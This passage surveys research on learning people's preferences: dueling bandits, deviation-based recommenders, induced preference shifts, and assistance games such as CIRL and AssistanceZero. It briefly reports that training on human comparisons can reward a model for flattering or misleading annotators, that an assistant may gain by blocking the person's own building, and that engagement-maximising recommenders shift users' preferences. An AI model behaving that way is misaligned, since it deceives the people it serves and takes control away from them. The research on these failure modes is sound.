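After round $T_0$, it offers the item that best fits its estimate, in both places.

In step 4, the two items share a feature the user knows well and differ in the one the user knows least about. Someone who knows how much they like light, but not how much noise bothers them, might choose between two equally bright rooms, one quiet and one loud. Whichever they pick, they learn something about noise. The helper in Chan and colleagues' Proposition 2 also arranges trials, but it has to overrule the person to do so.

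As in other dueling bandits, regret counts both of the items offered. If $\gamma$ is the larger of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$d^2\, T^{1/2 + \gamma},$$

ignoring logarithms. Regret per round goes to zero, but slowly if the user learns slowly. To halve this limit on regret per round, the system needs four times as many rounds when $\gamma$ is close to zero, 16 times as many when it is 1/4, and 1,024 times as many when it is 0.4. Yao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, so theirs is close to the best possible for a fast learner. They leave open how much it could improve for a slow one.

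The system needs only rough limits on $\gamma$, the constants and the user's prior experience, which is far less than Guo and colleagues' observers had to know about the learner. But the theorem assumes a catalogue so dense that it has an item close to almost any combination of features. A large music library may nearly meet this assumption, but a set of three desk layouts does not.

### Users who know more than the system

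Sometimes users know more than the recommender. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends a dangerous road because it is empty, not knowing that local drivers avoid it. If these drivers ignore the advice, the app can infer that something is wrong with the road before anyone has an accident there.

In their model, a back road is better than the main road by $x\theta + z$. Both the driver and the app know $x$, which depends on the trip. Every driver also knows $\theta$, which describes the roads themselves, but the app knows only a range for it. Only the app sees today's traffic, $z$, which varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The app then sends the driver a message, and the driver works out what it implies about the traffic and chooses a road.

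Suppose $x$ is 1, the true $\theta$ is 0.3, and the app has narrowed $\theta$ only to between 0.2 and 0.6. Today $z$ is −0.35, so the main road is slightly better. The app uses the midpoint of its range, 0.4, and estimates the back road's advantage at 0.05, so it recommends the back road. The driver knows that on this trip the app recommends the back road whenever $z$ is above −0.4. On such days $z$ averages 0.56, so the driver expects an advantage of 0.86 and follows the advice. Every driver with a $\theta$ in the app's range would have done the same, so the driver's choice does not narrow the range further.

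Learning stalls in this way once the app is moderately well informed. If its range has width $w$, the chance that it learns anything from the next driver is at most about $e^{-c/w}$ for some constant $c$. Each driver loses only a little on average, but this loss hardly shrinks, so total regret grows almost in proportion to the number of drivers. In simulations with a range of width 0.3, the app learned nothing in 10,000 trials.

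Komiyama and Noda propose a third message, "on the fence". Suppose the app sends it whenever its estimate is between −0.1 and 0.1. In the example, the driver now infers that $z$ is about −0.4, expects a disadvantage of 0.1 and takes the main road. The app learns that $\theta$ is below about 0.4, which halves the range of possible values. This adds little regret, because the app sends the message only when the two roads look about equally good. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many drivers there are. After 10,000 drivers it averaged 0.127, compared with 11.82 when the app always recommended a road.

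They also tested an app that used only two messages but concentrated on learning at first. It had a regret of 3.23, most of which fell on the early drivers.

A company therefore shouldn't judge a recommender by how often people follow it. Users may follow it often because its advice is good, or because they trust it enough to ignore what they know. Real people may be less trusting than these drivers, though, since the players in Pandya and colleagues' experiment seldom took the computer's advice straight away.

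The method also depends on identifying which users are experts. A local driver who ignores the advice probably has a reason, but someone who has just moved to the city may be wrong.

### Did the recommendation reveal the taste or create it?

All these models assume that the user's taste is fixed, but a person may come to like jazz because an app keeps playing it. Earlier sections discussed whether people discover their preferences or construct them. If they construct them, a recommender can influence what they come to like, and its operator may gain from that influence.

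Let $v_n$ be how much a listener values a jazz track after hearing $n$ of them. Suppose it starts at −1.4 and each track moves it a tenth of the way towards 0.4:

$$v_{n+1} = v_n + 0.1\,(0.4 - v_n).$$

If the listener accepts the next track according to the logit formula, with silence worth 0, the probability of accepting it is 20% at first, 44% after ten tracks, and eventually about 60%.

We can read this as a change of taste, in which the listener disliked jazz and exposure drew their taste towards it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a system that similarly draws its users' preferences towards whatever it recommends. We can also read the formula as learning, in which case the listener would always have enjoyed jazz at 0.4, but wrongly expected to dislike it and corrected a tenth of the remaining error with each track.

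Both readings give the same probability of a click after every possible sequence of offers, so no amount of click data can separate them. A randomised experiment on what the app plays wouldn't help either. It could show that playing jazz leads to more clicks on jazz, but both readings predict that. The readings differ in the value of the first track, which was 0.4 to the learner and −1.4 to the person whose taste changed. The app therefore benefited the learner, but it gave the other person music they disliked until their taste changed.

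Asking the listener about the first track might settle the matter if they answered accurately, but ratings are an imperfect check. Komiyama and Noda cite two studies in which earlier ratings biased later ones. Lankireddy and colleagues cite work by Adomavicius and others showing that the ratings an online shop displays can affect people's preferences when they consume the product.

Field data are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Lankireddy and colleagues, Nguyen and others found in 2014 that a film site's recommendations narrowed over time, and that users who followed them had a positive experience. The recommendations may have narrowed because the system was shrinking people's tastes, or because people were finding out what they liked and watching more of it. In Lankireddy and colleagues' own model, tastes do change, and a system that explores less can push users' preferences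 further apart.

### Measuring a shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting such effects before a company releases a new recommender. They train a neural network on records of what earlier systems offered and what people chose. The network infers each user's current preferences by assuming that preferences produce choices according to a version of the logit, then simulates how those preferences would develop under the new system.

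They judge the result by comparing it with changes they consider relatively safe. One baseline is the preferences people started with. The other is the preferences people would develop if the system made random recommendations, which stands in for having no recommender. A system scores badly if people end up choosing things they wouldn't have valued under either baseline.

They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table gives the total value of what users chose, measured by three sets of preferences.

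| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the other two scores added to its goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second system did best by the measure companies normally use, and worst by the other two. It moved users towards preferences that made them more predictable and so easier to engage. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that such shifts would increase engagement, so it shows that they can happen but not how often they do.

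These scores use the simulation's true preferences, which a company wouldn't have. When the researchers trained and scored the recommenders using only the model learned from past choices, the ranking of the two long-term systems stayed the same. But the estimated total for the system without a penalty, the one that most needed checking, was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. The estimate for the other system was nearly right.

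The method can't distinguish between the two readings of the jazz example because it counts whatever drives someone's current choices as their preferences. It would report a shift in both cases, so a penalty for moving away from the initial preferences would discourage the app from playing jazz to someone who would have loved it.

### Whose preferences count?

Even perfect knowledge of how preferences change wouldn't settle what the system should do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He values each one he is shown at −100 in his natural state and at +100 if he already believes in such theories. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and he returns to his natural state if the system leaves him alone. We can set the value of leaving him alone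 at zero.

Over ten rounds of conspiracy theories, Bob's ratings at the time add up to −100 + 900 = 800. The total is −1,000 by his original preferences and +1,000 by his final ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. The table shows what each rule does if Bob starts in his natural state.

| The system should do best by | Does it show Bob conspiracy theories? |
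|---|---|
| His preferences at each moment | Yes |
| His final preferences | Yes |
| His initial preferences | No |
| The preferences he would have had without the system | No |
| His preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | No |
| His current preferences, looking only one round ahead | No |
| Preferences that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers |
| All the preferences he could have, leaving him no worse off by any of them | No |

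Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement come closest to the first rule. The usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles the second, because annotators judge a response after reading it. Training can then reward a model for flattering or misleading the annotators.

The rules that protect Bob fail in other cases. If he starts as a believer, a system that follows his initial preferences will keep him one. A system that looks only one round ahead may show clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

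The last rule is the most cautious, and in Bob's case it permits no action by the system. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a case where the influence looks desirable. For example, Bob might dread exercise and come to love it after his first run.

He might also have been mistaken about what he would enjoy. In this model, a person's state includes their beliefs as well as their tastes, so a preference based on a wrong expectation still counts as a preference. Someone who would love a desk by the window, but wrongly expects a cold draught there, would prefer to stay against the wall. A system that followed the last rule couldn't move their desk to the window even for a day, so they might never find out that there is no draught.

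## Assistance games: helping someone who knows what they want

Some people know exactly where they want their desk, and the helper only has to find out. They can choose their actions partly to make their preferences clear. Researchers call this situation an assistance game. The assistive bandit grew out of it, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan worked on both.

### A hidden goal

Suppose someone wants to open a folder on their computer, and an assistant tries to offer a shortcut. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a Markov decision process in which the assistant can see everything except the person's goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can choose to do nothing. The assistant starts with a probability for each goal and a model of how the person would pursue it, and updates the probabilities after each of the person's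 actions.

A decision process with a hidden part is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. POMDPs are hard to solve, and Fern and colleagues proved that they are no easier in the worst case when only the goal is hidden. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in general. But the proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

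To exclude such cases, they assume that the person is competent alone, accepts every useful offer, and loses nothing from a useless one. The assistant earns a point each time it offers the step that the person then takes. Under these assumptions, the assistant can do well without planning ahead, by always offering the step the person is most likely to take. On average, it scores below an assistant that knows the goal by at most the entropy of the goal distribution, in bits.

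The reason is easiest to see when each goal has only one right next step. The assistant offers the most likely step, so if the person rejects it and takes another, the goals that fit that other step had at most half of the remaining probability. Each wrong offer thus at least halves the total probability of the goals still possible. If the person's goal started with probability $p$, this can happen at most $\log_2(1/p)$ times, and the average of this number over all goals, weighted by their probability, is the entropy. With eight equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most three wrong offers. If the person wants one folder 90% of the time and each of ten others 1% of the time, it makes at most 0.8 wrong offers on average.

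In tests with two computer games and a real folder-navigation task, assistants built on this framework substantially reduced people's work. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that simpler, purpose-built systems could handle the same tasks. Their assumptions also exclude much of what makes a learner hard to help. A greedy learner may not be competent without help, and a helper who overrules an epsilon-greedy learner's experiments can leave the learner worse off.

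### Giving up reward to send a signal

The person in this model has a fixed way of behaving and never tries to make the assistant's job easier. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player who can. Both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and the person's taste $\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot knows how likely each possible $\theta$ is, and has to work out the rest from the states and actions it sees. The best pair of strategies maximises

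$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \beta^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor.

With ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that learns from someone's behaviour that they value coffee could try to get coffee for itself. Sharing the reward leads the robot to bring the person coffee instead, and also gives the person a reason to teach. Making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to show a robot how to do it, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if something goes wrong.

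Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to illustrate the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two items, in any combination. The robot sees what they made and then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose first that the person ignores the robot and makes whatever is worth more to them now. They make two paperclips if $\theta$ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. When the robot sees two staples, it infers that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. It would make 50 of each only if it saw the person make one of each, and this person would do that only if they valued the two equally.

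This is a poor result for someone with a $\theta$ of 0.49, who only slightly prefers staples and would rather have 100 mixed items than 90 staples.

| The person makes | Worth to the person | The robot makes | Worth to the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. This choice is better for the person whenever 51 is more than both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, so for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. If the robot expects the person to use this wider range, its best responses stay the same, so neither player has a reason to change.

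Averaged over all tastes, the total rises just from 69 to 69.27, because only 11% of possible values of $\theta$ fall in that range. But the pair would average only 69.28 if the robot knew $\theta$ from the start, so the signal recovers almost all of what they lose through the robot's ignorance.

An observer who took the choice at face value would conclude that a person who made one of each was indifferent. The error is slight here. It arises because the person chose with the observer in mind, which neither revealed preference nor the logit formula allows for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even when they aren't the best way to do the task.

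They also tested this in a simulated navigation problem with 500 random reward functions. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive one visited the other good places too, and the robot then performed significantly better. The robot learned most when it assumed a moderate amount of error in the demonstrations. If it assumed none, many reward functions predicted the same path, and the demonstrator couldn't show it which was right. The demonstrators were computer programs that were given the robot's method of interpreting demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people teach.

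### Working out the best pair of strategies

To find the best strategies, we can imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see but doesn't know $\theta$. Before each move, the coordinator gives the person a complete rule saying what to do for every possible taste, and tells the robot what to do. This turns the game into a POMDP for one decision-maker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this reduction to prove that the robot needs only the current state and its current probabilities for $\theta$, not the whole history.

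But the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible tastes. If the person has three possible actions and ten possible tastes, the coordinator has to consider $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. The method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger games that could then be solved, the person's best strategy still included teaching.

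A real person may not follow their half of the best pair of strategies, so the robot has to guess whether they are signalling. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a simple building task to show how much this can matter. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two more to place. The person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs the next block at the side of the stack, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

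Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/4 for A, and the person wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that expects ordinary expert behaviour reasons that someone who wanted B would have done the same half the time. Its probability for A rises only to

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 3/4 \times 1/2} = 0.4,$$

so it puts the last block on top and completes B. Putting a block on top instead would only have made the robot certain of B. Whatever the person does, they get the wrong shape, and assuming that they are more rational doesn't help.

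A robot that expects signals reasons instead that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, where nobody could misread it, so a block at the side must mean A. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot corrigible, meaning that the person can correct it.

An obvious objection is that the person may not be signalling. Suppose they want A a quarter of the time, as the robot assumes, and pick at random between the side and the top when they want B. The first robot always completes B and is right 75% of the time. The second wrongly completes A whenever someone who wants B starts at the side, so it is right only 62.5% of the time, although it is always right with a person who does signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to the person's actions, even if its model of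 the person is inaccurate, and so gives the person more control. This is a good argument for users who learn how the robot interprets them, but a first-time user may not know that they have sent a signal.

### Acting before the helper is sure

Developers of language models fit a reward model first and then train against it. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that an assistant can do better if it acts while still uncertain and keeps learning as it acts. In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the person wants. The person is out, so the robot makes the crust, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling later.

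Suppose the crust and the filling take half an hour each, and the person will be back in half an hour. A robot that has to learn the whole reward before it starts cooking will finish in 90 minutes. A robot that makes the crust while it waits will finish in 60. It could also finish in 60 by guessing the filling, but with two equally likely fillings it would be wrong half the time. The robot that starts with the crust only has to ask about fillings it has the ingredients for, since its other uncertainties don't affect what it can do today.

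An ideal assistant does at least as well as this two-stage approach, because it can choose to ask first and act later. A real assistant can still do worse, because it has to solve a harder problem and needs a model of how the person behaves. Shah and colleagues showed that once we fix that model, finding the best assistant amounts to solving a POMDP. Until recently, researchers had solved these POMDPs only for games with at most about 20 possible goals.

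### Building houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled this up to a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, played on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person sees the plan of the house to be built. Either player can place or break a block, which earns both of them 1 point if it brings the grid closer to the plan and loses them 1 point if it takes it further away. So if the assistant is 70% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, and below 50% it does better to wait. Real houses are much more regular than the number of possible goals suggests, so a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest.

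Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO, which adjusts the assistant's behaviour directly in response to rewards. It failed, probably because most blocks the assistant places early in training are wrong, so the rewards mainly push it to build nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, along with some other changes, helped a little. But they warn that an assistant trained this way may gain by stopping the person from building, so that it can place the blocks itself.

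AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules, which determine who has won, but an assistant is told neither what the person wants to build nor what they will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both. The network outputs the probability that the person wants each type of block at each position, and the probability of each action they might take. The search uses these predictions to estimate the reward from each sequence of actions.

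The table shows the results for 1,000 houses that the assistants had not seen in training, with a simulated person who imitated human players.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | |
| PPO, after tuning | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the improvement came from what the network had learned.

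The choice of simulated person also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models with recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. After ten minutes, the human players had completed 80% of a house. A noisily optimal model had completed 99%, and it predicted people's individual actions far worse than any model that imitated them. A purely imitative model predicted actions well but completed only 41%, because its small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with some planning and reached 75%. Assistants trained with the noisily optimal model were also among the least helpful to the other simulated people. The human players knew exactly what to build, so noisy optimality can be a poor description of how people act even when they fully know their goal.

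Sixteen people then built a house with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, when it made a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

An assistant trained to imitate the expert helper scored only 1.7, but it had learned from just nine sessions, so it is a weak baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to training on human comparisons, but they didn't test against that method, because it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful. They suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task and another would judge whether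 the assistant completed it, so the assistant would earn no reward for merely convincing the user that it had.

### Preferences that change every round

Unlike these experiments, proofs by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee that a person and an assistant will learn to work together in a repeated game. In each of $T$ rounds, the person learns their current preference $\theta_t$ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and acts in response. Both then see the reward, which is between 0 and 1. Because the preference can change from round to round, the assistant has to learn what the person's actions mean rather than learn the preference once.

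They compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of rules, one telling the person how to act on each preference and the other telling the assistant how to respond to each action. Assistance regret is

$$R^\alpha_T = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(\pi_H, \pi_A) - \sum_{t=1}^T r_t,$$

where $r_t(\pi_H, \pi_A)$ is what the fixed rules would have earned in round $t$, and $r_t$ is what the pair did earn. With $\alpha$ at 1 this is ordinary regret. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. If the best rules earn 1 per round, regret of zero therefore guarantees only 0.63 per round.

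This weaker standard is necessary because even finding good rules is hard. Suppose a person has six equally common types of working day and can ring a bell once or twice to tell the assistant how to arrange the room. Arrangement A suits days of types 1, 2, 3 and 4, B suits 1, 2 and 5, and C suits 3, 4 and 6. Two signals allow only two arrangements. B and C together suit every type of day, but someone who starts with the arrangement that suits the most types will pick A, and adding B or C then covers only five types.

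Here we can check every combination, but 100 arrangements and ten signals give about 17 trillion. Finding the best one is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a share $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any efficient way of learning to do better than this in the assistance game would also solve the coverage problem. That would imply that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which almost nobody expects.

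Known algorithms can achieve a share of $1 - 1/e$ by exploiting diminishing returns. Arrangement B covers three types of day by itself but adds only one to what A already covers. In general, each new pair of a signal and a response adds less when the assistant already has more pairs.

The two players must also learn without a common planner. In the proposed solution, the person uses past preferences to work out a good pair of rules, one for each player. They follow their own rule and revise the plan only about $\sqrt{T}$ times. The assistant doesn't know the plan, so for each action the person might take, it runs a separate bandit algorithm that can adapt when the best response changes. With $p$ changes, the regret from adapting grows like $\sqrt{Tp}$. Since $p$ is about $\sqrt{T}$, the regret is of order $T^{3/4}$.

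The players can reduce this to about $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate, if they agree on a code in advance. The person then announces each new plan through a short sequence of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. Halving the regret per round takes four times as many rounds with the code and 16 times as many without it. Whether the players could reach the faster rate without a code is an open question.

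These guarantees are informative only after many rounds. If both players have ten actions, and we ignore logarithms and unknown constants, the bound without a code is about $100\,T^{3/4}$. It falls below $T$, the largest possible loss, only after 100 million rounds. With the code, the bound falls below $T$ after about 40,000 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

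They also assume that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the players do. If an adversary could choose each preference after studying the earlier rounds, the pair could do worse than the best fixed rules indefinitely, by at least 1/6 per round with two signals and nearly 1/2 with many. A listener who comes to like jazz because an app keeps playing it also breaks this assumption. The theorem doesn't cover that listener, even though their tastes may change much more predictably than an adversary's choices.

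### What a learner can't signal

In all these games, the person knows what they want before they act. In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, the person has to learn their own preferences from rewards that the helper never sees.

| Game | What the person knows before acting | What the helper sees |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The whole reward function | The state and both players' actions |
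| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' repeated game | This round's preference, and so the reward for every pair of actions | Both players' actions and the reward |
| Assistive bandit | The rewards from earlier pulls | The person's suggestions and its own pulls |

The helper therefore can no longer choose well using only its beliefs about the rewards, because the value of a trial also depends on what the person has experienced. A person learns something from their first day by the window, but almost nothing from another day after a year there.

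A helper that expects signals can also perform badly when the person is still learning what they like. On the first day, someone who knows nothing about the three desk layouts suggests one at random. If the helper treats this suggestion as a deliberate message and keeps that layout, it will have chosen the best one only a third of the time.

But a learner can still cooperate by agreeing with the helper to use win-stay-lose-shift as a code for how each day went. Unlike the signal in the paperclip game, this code requires the learner to give up nothing, because the helper is free to ignore the learner's suggestions.
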